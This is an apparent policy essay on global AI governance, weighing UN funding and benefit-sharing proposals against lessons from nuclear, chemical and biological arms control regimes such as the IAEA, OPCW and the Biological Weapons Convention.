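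Correcting mistakes later works better for societies than for individuals. If a patient dies after software gives a wrong diagnosis, withdrawing the software helps later patients but not that one. A more serious doubt is whether governments will keep the power to make corrections. Guterres said in November 2026 that power was moving from states to a few companies and people, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). If AI companies became rich enough to block any tax on themselves, a country that had put off taxing them might lose the chance. Cass-Beggs and colleagues argue, for a related reason, that promises to redistribute the gains from AI are more likely to hold if governments make them before the gains arrive. This is a good argument for settling tax rules early, but it does not show that an inspectorate should write them.

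The last premise combines two claims, one about distraction and one about membership. The blogger unifixion makes the first in *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates*, arguing that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has been fairly successful at limiting the spread of nuclear weapons because it sticks to that task. If campaigners used the agency to promote women's rights in Iran, it would lose its credibility, and Iran would acquire nuclear weapons without becoming feminist. On this view, the more urgent the problem, the narrower the mandate should be.

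This is an intuition more than evidence, and the IAEA is an awkward example. The same post mentions that the agency also helps countries develop nuclear power, and the nuclear treaty offers peaceful use of nuclear energy to states that give up the bomb. A second task need not ruin an inspectorate if it encourages states to let inspectors in; the danger comes from tasks that give the inspected government new reasons to refuse.

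As for membership, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council in September 2026 that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). A body that also redistributed American companies' profits would be even less welcome in Washington. But Kratsios was objecting to where talks alone might lead, so the United States might object to a narrow mandate too. Other governments want a broader one. In the General Assembly's debate that month, 128 of 194 speeches raised AI, and equitable access was one of the main themes. A body that only imposed limits would offer those governments little beyond the safety they would share anyway.

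So the argument works well for jobs and discrimination. For access, it shows that inspectors should not run an aid programme, but not whether aid should be part of the same deal.

### What the UN can add

UN human rights law applies whatever technology a government uses. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI wanted to base AI governance on it, which would spare states from negotiating a new definition of unfair treatment. Committees of independent experts review how states carry out the main treaties, and some can hear complaints from individuals if the state concerned has agreed. The committees cannot fine a government or make it switch off a biased system. Their findings mostly help people who have lawyers, journalists or opposition parties to act on them, so this protection is weakest in the countries where people need it most.

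The UN has also widened the discussion. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. More than 2,600 people applied for the panel's 40 seats, according to the Digital Cooperation Fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026). When the Dialogue first met, in July 2026, 111 of the participating countries had never joined a discussion of AI before, by Guterres's count. This is good evidence of attendance but not yet of influence, because neither the panel nor the Dialogue has authority over developers.

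Much of the UN's remaining work on AI is capacity-building, which means helping a country acquire the skills, equipment and offices to use and regulate a technology itself. The UN sorts countries into five tiers, from those with almost no relevant infrastructure to those that build leading models. It recommends that countries in the lowest tier have a minimum of computing power, local data, trained people and models they can adapt, along with a national strategy. In 2024, 59% of all member states and 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy.

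Some of this also affects safety. The UN's scientific panel reported in November 2026 that AI models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. Local testers can find failures that a developer in California would miss. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, also wants small states to have a "kill switch" that would cut off their access to a foreign model in an emergency, and would make it "a condition of the sale". Barbados can write that into its own contracts without a new treaty, but a developer may refuse the clause because it can easily do without 280,000 customers. A UN agency could draft standard terms for many small countries to insist on together.

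Funding is the weakest part of the UN's contribution. In September 2024 the advisory body recommended a global fund for AI, but in the Global Digital Compact, adopted the same month, governments asked the Secretary-General only for "innovative voluntary financing options" (United Nations, *Objective 5.9*). He replied in July 2025 by suggesting an initial $1 billion to $3 billion, which could move a group of countries out of the lowest tier within two to four years. In February 2026 he called for the fund again in New Delhi (UN News, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*, 2026). He described the $3 billion target as less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue (Global Issues, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*, 2026).

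In November the fund was still a proposal. Guterres told reporters that the General Assembly had proposed it, but Verum Signal's fact-check, *UN Secretary-General Guterres Press Conference* (2026), found that he had put the idea to the Assembly. The distinction matters because a request for options does not commit any government to pay.

He was speaking in Bridgetown, Barbados, at a summit on AI safety held by the UN and the Barbadian government on 23 November. The summit produced the Bridgetown Call to Action, which urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that train and run AI models, to give every country a basic level of computing power. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)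 mentions no sum for the pools. Sharing makes sense for small islands that could never fill a data centre of their own. Members of a pool would have to agree on whose law applied and who could use the chips first, and a pool large enough to train a dangerous model would need inspecting.

| Scheme | Sum | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UN Digital Cooperation Fund | $8.6 million committed by March 2026 | Operating since 2023, with AI as one of several subjects |
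| UN Global Fund for AI | $3 billion sought | Proposed |
| Regional pools of AI chips | None stated | Proposed in November 2026 |
| Gates Foundation money for access to AI | $1 billion | Pledged in September 2026 |
| African AI fund | $60 billion | Announced in early 2025 |

The proposed fund's target is about 350 times what donors had committed to the Digital Cooperation Fund, which also pays for work on open-source software and digital public services. The Digital Cooperation Fund was still seeking donations to bring delegates from developing countries to the Global Dialogue. One private foundation has pledged a third of the proposed fund's target, according to AsiaOne's *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality* (2026).

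The largest figure in the table deserves the most caution. The United Nations warns that several recent announcements did not identify a source of funding, and that even if the African fund reached all 54 African countries, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might still get nothing. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002, is a useful model. National bodies design its programmes, independent experts review them, and further payments depend on results. An international fund can therefore place conditions on its money without having any power over the countries that receive it.

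### Whether safety can be had without sharing the gains

The most serious objection to the narrow-mandate argument is that governments and the UN cannot have safety without fairness. A country asked to give up a valuable technology will want those who keep it to share the gains. Mottley told the summit that safety and inclusion are inseparable, and that a state unable to understand and regulate AI cannot protect its people (Tan, 2026, *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*).

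Benefit-sharing is the usual answer. It means giving countries that accept limits access to the technology, its gains or the means to use it. Some supporters present it as generosity, but it can also be a price. Suppose that joining an agreement costs a country C a year in lost opportunities. Its restraint lowers the yearly probability of a global disaster by d, such a disaster would cost the country L, and the other members pay it T a year for joining. If the country looks only to its own interests, it will join when

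d × L + T > C.

Suppose restraint would cost a country $2 billion a year and lower the yearly risk of a disaster by a tenth of a percentage point. The disaster would cost that country $1 trillion and everyone else $99 trillion. The country would save only $1 billion a year in expected losses, so it stays out. The rest of the world would save $99 billion a year if it joined, so paying it slightly more than $1 billion a year would change its decision and leave everybody better off.

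The figures are invented, but the reasoning shows why a purely restrictive treaty could fail even if every government believed in the danger. The bargain also has two weaknesses. Governments can exaggerate what they would give up, or start a risky project to be paid to stop it. And the payment depends on how much danger a country could cause, not on how poor it is. A middle-sized power with data centres and ambitious engineers could therefore demand a great deal, while Barbados could demand very little unless reckless companies might move there. So the objection is correct about countries that could build or host dangerous systems, but most of the world's poorest countries would still have to rely on aid.

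The fullest attempt to combine safety and sharing in one agreement comes from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose a framework convention, a treaty that sets general aims and leaves the detail to later agreements called protocols. The convention's aims would be to realise and share AI's benefits, reduce its global risks, and make legitimate decisions about its future. Three of the nine possible protocols would cover access, benefit-sharing and global public goods, such as vaccines that no company has enough reason to develop. Others would cover public safety, military uses and the concentration of power.

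The protocol on public safety would divide AI systems by risk. Low-risk systems would need no international regulation, and riskier ones would need licences based on common standards. Only a joint international laboratory could develop very high-risk systems, and nobody could develop extreme-risk systems until adequate safeguards existed. A council would make the political decisions, a scientific commission would advise it, and an agency would set standards and monitor compliance. There would also be a procedure for settling disputes.

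This design supports much of the narrow-mandate argument. It puts fairness and safety under one treaty but gives safety its own protocol and agency, so the officials who monitor developers need not also distribute aid. The joint laboratory is the exception. If it were the only place allowed to build the most powerful systems, it would also control the most valuable ones, so its members would have to agree on who could use them before opening it. Cass-Beggs and colleagues give priority to the safety protocol because the risks may arrive soon, but poorer countries could reasonably fear that the protocol on benefits would never follow once they had accepted the limits.

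Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh go further towards a single institution. They led the work for the World Internet Conference, which is based in Beijing. Their text dates from November 2025, and they posted it as a preprint a year later. They argue that advanced countries worry most about security and competitive advantage, while developing countries want technology and skills and will not cooperate on an agenda set by advanced countries. They propose a UN platform for AI safety and governance, mandated by the General Assembly, to balance safety, development and fairness. It would coordinate the UN's scattered work on AI, set standards and have "necessary implementation and oversight authority". States would take on binding duties gradually, through conventions.

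The platform would come with development funds, bonds, debt relief for countries that meet agreed targets, and controlled transfers of technology. In an emergency, countries would act together to suspend hazardous research, restrict the flow of money and technology, or halt a dangerous system's release. Richer and more advanced countries would have greater duties.

The proposal's account of what developing countries want is convincing, and the reception of AI at the General Assembly supports it. Its solution has more problems. An Assembly mandate is relatively easy to obtain but binds no state, so the real authority would have to come from treaties that the United States and China both signed. The proposal's criticism of export controls and "technological blockades" repeats a long-standing Chinese complaint and would not help it win support in Washington. And if one platform supervised safety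 and also coordinated development aid, countries might suspect it of overlooking breaches by favoured recipients, or of inventing breaches to save money.

A treaty can link benefits to compliance without putting one body in charge of both. The global body would inspect countries and report which were keeping to the limits, and a separate fund, run by a development bank or the UN, would pay those that were. States would also need to choose benefits that do not spread the danger. Medicines, money and supervised use of an AI model over the internet are fairly safe to share, but a copy of a powerful model is not, because nobody can take it back.

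Linking limits to aid is still risky, because a dispute about aid could delay limits that everyone needs, and donors might stop paying once recipients had closed their projects. If the danger were imminent, it would be sensible to agree on the limits first, with donors paying some of the aid in advance.

### Profits in two countries, lost jobs in fifty

Dividing the tasks this way is hardest when one country's gain is another's loss but nobody's life is at risk. Suppose AI companies in two countries earn an extra $1 trillion a year in profit, while fifty other countries each lose a million jobs that paid an average of $3,000 a year. The extra profits would cover the $150 billion in lost annual wages more than six times over, but the fifty governments cannot tax those profits.

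The fifty countries could tax what the companies sell to their residents. If local customers spent $100 billion a year on AI services, a 10% sales tax would raise $10 billion, or about 7% of the lost wages. Each country could do this without anyone else's agreement, and its tax office could enforce the tax by threatening to bar companies that did not pay from the market. But customers would bear part of the tax through higher prices, the two home governments might retaliate with tariffs, and companies could stop serving the smallest countries.

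A UN fund would be easier to set up but much too small. The proposed $3 billion is 2% of one year's losses, and Guterres intends it for skills and computing power, not for replacing wages. His 2025 report also suggests that large technology platforms could donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of relevant transactions. Even at the higher rate, raising $3 billion would take $6 trillion of transactions. Raising $150 billion, enough to cover the year's losses, would take $300 trillion, more than twice the output of the world economy. The airline ticket charge has raised an average of roughly $130 million a year. A UN fund of this kind would need honest auditors but not an enforcement body, because donors could stop giving without breaking any rule.

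A levy set by treaty could raise enough. The two home countries would collect, say, 10% of the extra profits and pay $100 billion a year into a common fund, which would cover two-thirds of the lost wages. The levy is the only one of the three that needs international enforcement, because both countries would save money by undercounting the profits or leaving the treaty.

But enforcement would require published accounts, independent auditors and a tribunal, rather than data-centre inspections. If a home country failed to pay, the treaty could let the other fifty recover the money from the companies' sales on their territory. The 2021 international agreement on a 15% minimum corporate tax similarly lets other countries collect what a company's home country leaves untaxed. The United States later obtained an exemption for its own multinationals, which suggests that such a levy would be fragile.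 Giving the job to the global enforcement body would not make the levy more secure, and a powerful country that lost a tax dispute might expel the body's safety inspectors as well.

The harder problem is getting the two countries to sign. They might do so in return for access to the fifty countries' markets, or for those countries' acceptance of limits on AI, so their signing again depends on the bargain over benefits. Cass-Beggs and colleagues hope that states will commit themselves before they know who will gain. The chance to do that is passing, because the leading developers are already American and Chinese.

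They also mention the Windfall Clause, a proposal that each AI company promise in advance to donate its profits above a very high threshold, such as 1% of world output, which is now more than $1 trillion. The clause would yield nothing in this example, because the two countries' companies would together earn only $1 trillion in extra profit. A lower threshold would help, if companies agreed to it. Under any of these schemes, the fifty governments would still have to decide which workers to pay, how much and for how long.

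## How nuclear, chemical and biological weapons control divides the work

In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority should own nearly everything needed to make a nuclear bomb. The proposal failed, and no government has since seriously proposed anything closer to a global enforcement body. The arrangements governments later accepted leave most of the work to states. International inspectors check nuclear and chemical activity but not biological activity, and serious punishment depends on the Security Council or on individual countries.

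### The Baruch Plan

The plan grew out of a March 1946 report by Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power agency. They doubted that inspection alone could work. The same uranium plant can serve a power station or a bomb, so inspectors would have to guess at each government's intentions. If an international authority alone could lawfully mine uranium or run dangerous plants, inspectors would have a much easier job, because anyone else who did so would already be breaking the rules. Countries would keep the safer work, such as small research reactors. Acheson and Lilienthal also thought that able people would not want a job that consisted only of policing, which they wrote "does not appeal to the imagination" (quoted in Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*).

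President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the UN that June. He added penalties for countries that broke the rules and wanted the permanent members of the Security Council to give up their veto over those penalties. The United States, which had the only atomic bombs, would dispose of them once the system was running.

The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with countries banning and destroying nuclear weapons before discussing controls, and it wanted to keep the veto. In December ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission backed the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The vote had little effect, because the Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council. It tested its own bomb in August 1949.

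Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They attribute the failure of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, to the approaching Cold War, reluctance to give up sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. One of the works emphasises the Soviet belief that the plan would make American dominance permanent. This explanation is persuasive because the Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and stop its research while the United States still had its bombs, and even afterwards only the Americans would have known how to build them. A country behind in AI would have the same complaint about a freeze on new training runs if the leading countries kept their existing models.

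The veto may have mattered less than Baruch thought. Acheson considered the talk of punishment useless, because no vote could punish a great power without a war. But the demand to give up the veto gave the Soviet Union another reason to refuse. Most UN members at the time sided with the United States, and without a veto the Soviet Union could not have stopped them from voting to punish it.

### The nuclear chain of control

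President Eisenhower made the next proposal, a far more modest one, when he suggested an international atomic agency in a 1953 speech. The IAEA opened in Vienna four years later to help countries use nuclear energy and to check that they did not divert the help to weapons, but it owned no mines and had no monopoly.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 gave the agency much more to check. The treaty is a bargain between two groups of countries. The five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep them for the time being, but promised not to pass them on and to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA check all their nuclear material. In return, they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and countries that had the technology promised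 to share it.

Many members think the five have not kept their side of the bargain. Di Sario (2026), in *Inside the IAEA, where the world's nuclear order is secured*, reports that the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. India, Pakistan and Israel, which all have nuclear weapons, never joined the NPT.

For members without nuclear weapons, control works in four steps:

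1. The state declares its nuclear material and facilities. A national office keeps the accounts and reports every significant change.
2. The IAEA compares the accounts with what its inspectors find. They weigh and sample material, seal containers and install cameras.
3. If something is wrong, the agency's director general reports it to the Board of Governors, on which 35 countries sit. The board can find the state in non-compliance by majority vote, and nobody has a veto.
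4. The board reports the state to the UN Security Council, which decides what happens next.

The IAEA can impose a few penalties itself, such as withdrawing technical help, but they are too weak to stop a determined government. So the IAEA inspects countries and judges whether they comply, while the Security Council handles serious punishment. The five countries with a veto on the Council are the same five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows to have nuclear weapons.

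The second step rests on simple bookkeeping:

opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock = material unaccounted for.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of enriched uranium, receives 40 kg and ships out 50 kg. It should have 90 kg left. If inspectors find 84 kg, they have to explain the missing 6 kg. Measurement errors and residue in the pipes might account for some of it, and the rest might have been taken to make a bomb. Inspectors can use this accounting to detect theft from a declared plant, but not to find a plant that the state never declared.

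All this is fairly cheap. By June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements, the contracts that let the IAEA inspect, according to the agency. In 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 checks on the ground at over 1,300 sites. Di Sario puts its staff at about 2,500, many of whom do other work, such as helping hospitals treat cancer. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) gives a regular budget of €442.1 million for 2026, including €171.4 million for verification. That is roughly €130,000 a year for each site.

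IAEA members froze the budget in cash terms even though there is a record amount of material to check. They also do not always pay on time, and the EU has expressed strong concern about €124.2 million in unpaid contributions, equal to nearly a third of the 2025 assessment. The regular budget covers inspections, but improvements in equipment and methods increasingly depend on donations, according to the IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026). An AI inspectorate would have the same difficulty if its largest contributors were also the countries with the most to inspect.

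### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Controls failed in Iraq because the government's declaration was incomplete and the inspectors did not notice. Iraq had joined the NPT and let the IAEA check its declared nuclear material, which was all there. But in the 1980s it also ran a secret programme to enrich uranium, partly in buildings close to those the inspectors visited. Outsiders learned the scale of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

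The Security Council then used Chapter VII to order Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, with inspectors free to go almost anywhere. By 1998 they had dismantled the nuclear programme. No international inspectorate has had more power, but that power came from Iraq's military defeat, so the case is a poor guide to what states would accept in peacetime. It also showed that inspectors generally needed to look beyond declared sites. In 1997 the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, which gives its inspectors more information and access to more places, but each state decides whether to accept it.

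In Iraq's second crisis, inspectors returned in November 2002 after four years away. In March 2003 the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. This did not stop the United States and Britain, two permanent members that had already decided to act, from invading that month without fresh authorisation from the Council. Later searches confirmed the inspectors' finding.

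Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) caught North Korea breaking its commitments, but the Security Council did not make it comply. Samples the inspectors took in 1992, when North Korea first let them in, showed that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. It then refused to show them two suspected waste sites. In April 1993 the IAEA's board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Council. The Council only called on it to comply, and China, which could have vetoed sanctions, abstained even from that vote.

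A deal with the United States froze the programme from 1994 until 2002, when North Korea expelled the inspectors. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the NPT, which allows withdrawal at three months' notice. The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council again in February, but the Council imposed no broad sanctions until October 2006, after the country's first nuclear test. The agency remains ready to return "if and when requested", according to the IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025*.

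The withdrawal clause is a serious weakness, because a country can build up its nuclear industry as a member and then leave. A treaty on AI would need a harsher exit clause, perhaps one requiring a departing country to return what it gained through membership, such as chips, although the country would still keep everything it had learned.

Iran's case has lasted longest, and every step in the process has both worked and failed at some point. In 2002 an exiled opposition group exposed secret nuclear sites. Inspectors confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations, the board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and by 2010 the Council had passed six resolutions, several of which imposed sanctions. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its programme and unusually thorough inspections in exchange for sanctions relief. The agreement was working by the agency's measurements when the United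 States withdrew in 2018, as Wasil and colleagues recount. After the United States restored its sanctions, Iran began to exceed the limits, and in February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol.

The latest crisis began in May 2025, when the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, reported that Iran had still not credibly explained undeclared nuclear material and activities at three places. The agency believed the sites had belonged to an organised secret programme that lasted until the early 2000s (IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025)). On 12 June the board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. China and Russia voted against the decision, and their votes would have blocked it in the Security Council.

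Israel attacked Iran the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed three nuclear facilities. The Council never had a chance to respond to the board's finding. IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) sets out what happened to the inspections:

| Date | Inspectors' access in Iran |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | The agency stops inspecting when the attacks begin and withdraws its inspectors. |
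| July 2025 | Iran passes a law suspending cooperation. |
| August and September 2025 | Inspections resume at the Bushehr power station, and the two sides agree in Cairo on procedures for all sites. |
| November 2025 | Iran ends the Cairo agreement on the day that the board demands information about its uranium. |
| February 2026 | Visits to undamaged sites stop when the United States and Israel attack again. |
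| June 2026 | Inspectors return to Bushehr only. |

UN sanctions on Iran came back into force in late September 2025, a few weeks after the Cairo agreement, but they did not get inspectors back into the bombed sites. In November 2026 inspectors still had no access to those sites, and the only place they had visited in the previous quarter was Bushehr (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). The IAEA also did not know the location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared on 12 June 2025 (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Inspectors had planned to visit the plant on 13 June, the day the bombing began.

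The missing uranium is much more worrying. The agency estimates that before the attacks Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade and enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. The agency aims to check such material about once a month, but by November 2026 it had not seen any of the uranium for 17 months. Satellite pictures showed vehicles coming and going at the entrance to a tunnel complex where Iran had stored some of it.

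Grossi told the Security Council in October 2026 that granting access was "Iran's legal obligation" (Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026)). Iran's ambassador to the IAEA replied in November that holding Iran responsible would blame the victim rather than the aggressor (Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026)). The objection has some force, although Press TV belongs to the Iranian state and Iran has obvious reasons to hide its uranium. A government that expects another attack will worry that a detailed inspection report could help its enemy choose targets. Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* quotes two other scholars who regard this as a general obstacle, because the openness that proves a country is complying also shows rivals where it is vulnerable. Inspections of data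 centres would create the same problem.

The bombing set back Iran's programme by destroying or badly damaging the three enrichment plants then known to be operating. It also deprived the rest of the world of its best information about the uranium. The attacks may not be the only reason for that loss, because Iran had been restricting inspections since 2021 and might have restricted them further anyway.

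### Chemical weapons: inspectors and national authorities

The chemical and biological treaties divide the same functions differently.

| Function | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling firms | National governments | National authorities that the treaty requires | National governments |
| Inspecting | IAEA | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | Nobody |
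| Judging breaches | IAEA board, by majority | The organisation's members, usually by two-thirds | No standing body; members consult or complain to the Security Council |
| Punishing | Security Council or individual states | Loss of membership rights; otherwise the Security Council or individual states | Security Council or individual states |
| Sharing benefits | Help with reactors, medicine and farming | Training and support for peaceful chemistry | A general promise to exchange knowledge |

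The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons for every member, including the great powers. It has to cover a large private industry, because many ingredients of chemical weapons are also used to make plastics, medicines or pesticides. Each member must therefore set up a national authority, an office that applies the treaty to firms and people there. A company that handles listed chemicals above set quantities reports to this office, which passes the information to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The OPCW then sends its own inspectors to a selection of plants. The lists are graded, so a few grams of sarin are monitored more closely than tonnes of an industrial solvent.

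In this arrangement, domestic officials with legal powers over the company do the routine work, and international inspectors check that they are doing it. The national authority, unlike the OPCW, can fine or prosecute a company. But a national authority might protect a favoured firm or a secret government programme, so the treaty also lets any member demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory at very short notice. The other country cannot refuse, and the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours.

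On paper, this is the strongest inspection power in any global weapons treaty, but no member used it in the treaty's first 25 years. Governments may have feared retaliatory demands, or the embarrassment of an inspection that found nothing. A power that depends on one government publicly accusing another may stay unused, so a global body for AI would do better to choose some inspection sites itself.

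In July 2023, with OPCW inspectors watching, the United States destroyed the last of the more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons that the convention's members had declared. The convention's main failure is Syria, which joined in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus. Syria gave up a declared stockpile of about 1,300 tonnes, but it kept some weapons and went on using them. The OPCW investigated and suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. Russia used its veto to protect Syria in the Security Council, which failed to follow through on the inspectors' work, as it had with North Korea.

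### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectorate. Members promise to pass national laws, and since 1987 they have sent one another yearly reports about laboratories, vaccine plants and disease outbreaks. Wasil and colleagues counted three full-time staff in the unit that supports the treaty's 187 members. A country that suspects a breach can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

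The Soviet Union secretly violated the Biological Weapons Convention, even though it was one of the treaty's three official custodians. Its Biopreparat programme employed more than 50,000 people and produced anthrax and smallpox, some of it for use in intercontinental missiles. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and other countries had no right to inspect the site. The full extent of the programme came out only after two senior scientists defected, in 1989 and 1992.

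Negotiations on an inspection protocol for biological weapons collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. American officials thought it would let a cheat hide work in undeclared buildings while exposing the secrets of honest drug companies. The first objection has merit because a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use the same equipment, and a small sample of bacteria can grow into a large stock within days, so weighing and counting are much less useful than they are for uranium. But nuclear inspections had the same weakness before 1991, and governments responded by giving inspectors more access.

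Wasil and colleagues conclude that the Soviet programme went undetected because the convention had no verification and relied on countries to report on themselves. That is probably right, although inspectors might not have found the programme either. Iraq hid a nuclear programme from inspectors who visited regularly. Inspections would probably have made a programme of 50,000 people very difficult to hide, but one of 50 people only slightly harder to hide.

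### Resolution 1540: an order to every country

None of these treaties was mainly about terrorists or smugglers. In early 2004 the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan admitted to selling nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea through a private network with workshops and middlemen in several countries. Some of those countries had no law against what the middlemen were doing.

In April 2004 the Security Council unanimously passed Resolution 1540 under Chapter VII. It requires every state to ban private groups from making, acquiring or transporting nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also account for and guard the relevant materials, and control their borders and exports. The Council usually responds to a particular crisis, but here it was in effect making law for the whole world, including countries that had refused to join the treaties on these weapons. Some governments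 objected that the Council's fifteen members should not legislate for everyone else.

Compliance has been slow and uneven. The Council asked for first reports within six months, but two years later 62 states had still not reported. Nearly all have now reported at least once. But reporting is a minimal step, and the committee that oversees the resolution has repeatedly found larger gaps in the control of biological materials than of nuclear or chemical ones. Many poorer countries lack the laws, or the trained officials to apply them. The committee arranges help for countries that ask, but it has no inspectors and does not punish anyone. It mostly relies on what governments tell it, so nobody knows how well the laws work in practice.

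The resolution is a useful precedent for AI and synthetic DNA because it left national governments to write and enforce the laws, and needed no new treaty. The Council could, for example, order every country to make DNA suppliers screen their orders, as long as no permanent member vetoed it. But DNA screening is a weakest-link problem, so laws that some countries did not enforce would not be good enough. Such an order would need inspections, and money for countries that could not afford to comply.

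### What the comparison offers AI, and where it fails

Wasil and colleagues compared five arrangements: the nuclear, chemical and biological ones, the American-Russian treaties on nuclear arsenals, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which member countries coordinate export controls. They conclude that an AI agreement would need strong verification, technical staff able to keep up with the field, benefits for those that join, and influence for both the leading AI countries and other regions. Enforcement was the common weakness, because the IAEA and the OPCW mostly depend on others to act on their findings. Wassenaar was weakened by its consensus rule, which let Russia block updates to the lists of controlled goods and prevented the other members from expelling it. An AI agreement with the same rule could end up with thresholds that are years out of date.

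Five cases cannot prove much about what makes a treaty work. Chemical weapons had inspectors and biological weapons did not, but the weapons themselves also differed. Lamberth and Scharre argue that governments mostly give up weapons that are not especially valuable to them. Countries have banned chemical weapons but kept nuclear ones, which cause far more suffering, because nuclear weapons are so useful for deterring enemies. If this is right, the OPCW succeeded partly because poison gas is of limited use, and frontier AI will be harder to limit because governments expect it to be extremely valuable. More encouragingly, they also find that agreements are easier to keep when the rule is simple and few countries need to sign, and only a few countries can train the most capable models.

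The most obvious flaw in the nuclear comparison is that software is easy to copy. Nuclear accounting works because uranium diverted to a secret plant is missing from the declared one. Copying an AI model leaves the original in place, so the opening stock, arrivals, departures and closing stock still balance after a theft. A copy also fits on a few portable drives and gives off no radiation.

Several of the works that Hatz reviews therefore propose controlling the chips that train AI models instead of the models. Chips are physical objects that nobody can copy over the internet, and only a few companies make the advanced ones. One of these works argues that counting chips could make verification about as manageable as it has been for nuclear weapons. This is plausible for large training runs, but counting chips does not help once a dangerous model has leaked, because running a model takes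 far fewer chips than training it. Limits on chips therefore have to work before a dangerous model exists. Uranium controls leave more room for failure, because a state that steals uranium still has to build the bomb.

Private companies also play a much larger role in AI than they did in the early nuclear industry, which governments created and mostly owned. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better model, since national authorities already apply it to thousands of private plants. However, Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*, points out that the OPCW, which oversees the convention, cannot make a company in San Francisco hand over its tests of whether a model could help someone produce a nerve agent. Sofi wants companies to be required to submit such tests to an outside body with the right expertise. The OPCW also needs the national authority to make a chemical company open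 its files, but AI has no treaty obliging governments to pass the necessary laws.

Another difference is that AI has many legitimate uses, while highly enriched uranium has so few that an unexplained stock is suspicious in itself. A data centre full of chips might be used to design medicines, recommend films or train a dangerous model, and it would look much the same from outside. Lamberth and Scharre compare a ban on all AI to a nineteenth-century ban on industrialisation. The chemical treaty handles a milder version of this problem by banning purposes, and uses lists and quantities to decide where inspectors look. A threshold of computing power could help decide where to look for AI, but inspectors would still have to find out what a large computing run was for, and the answer might be a trade secret.

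Governments also agree less about the danger of AI than about the danger of nuclear weapons. After Hiroshima, it was clear that an atomic bomb could destroy a city, but experts still disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful despite such differences, because learning why a nuclear method would fail for AI is valuable. That is fair, but it supports studying nuclear history more than copying the IAEA.

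A final difference is that the NPT mainly restrains countries without nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers accept inspections only at civilian sites they choose to offer. Limits on frontier AI would have to restrain the United States and China first, so the closest precedents are the treaties in which Washington and Moscow limited their own arsenals and inspected each other's bases, with no international body involved. The most recent of these, New START, worked for about a decade, mostly because each side could stop cooperating if the other did. A dispute over the war in Ukraine ended the inspections three years before the treaty expired. Russia halted them in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine.

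## Making and checking the rules: the global body and national regulators

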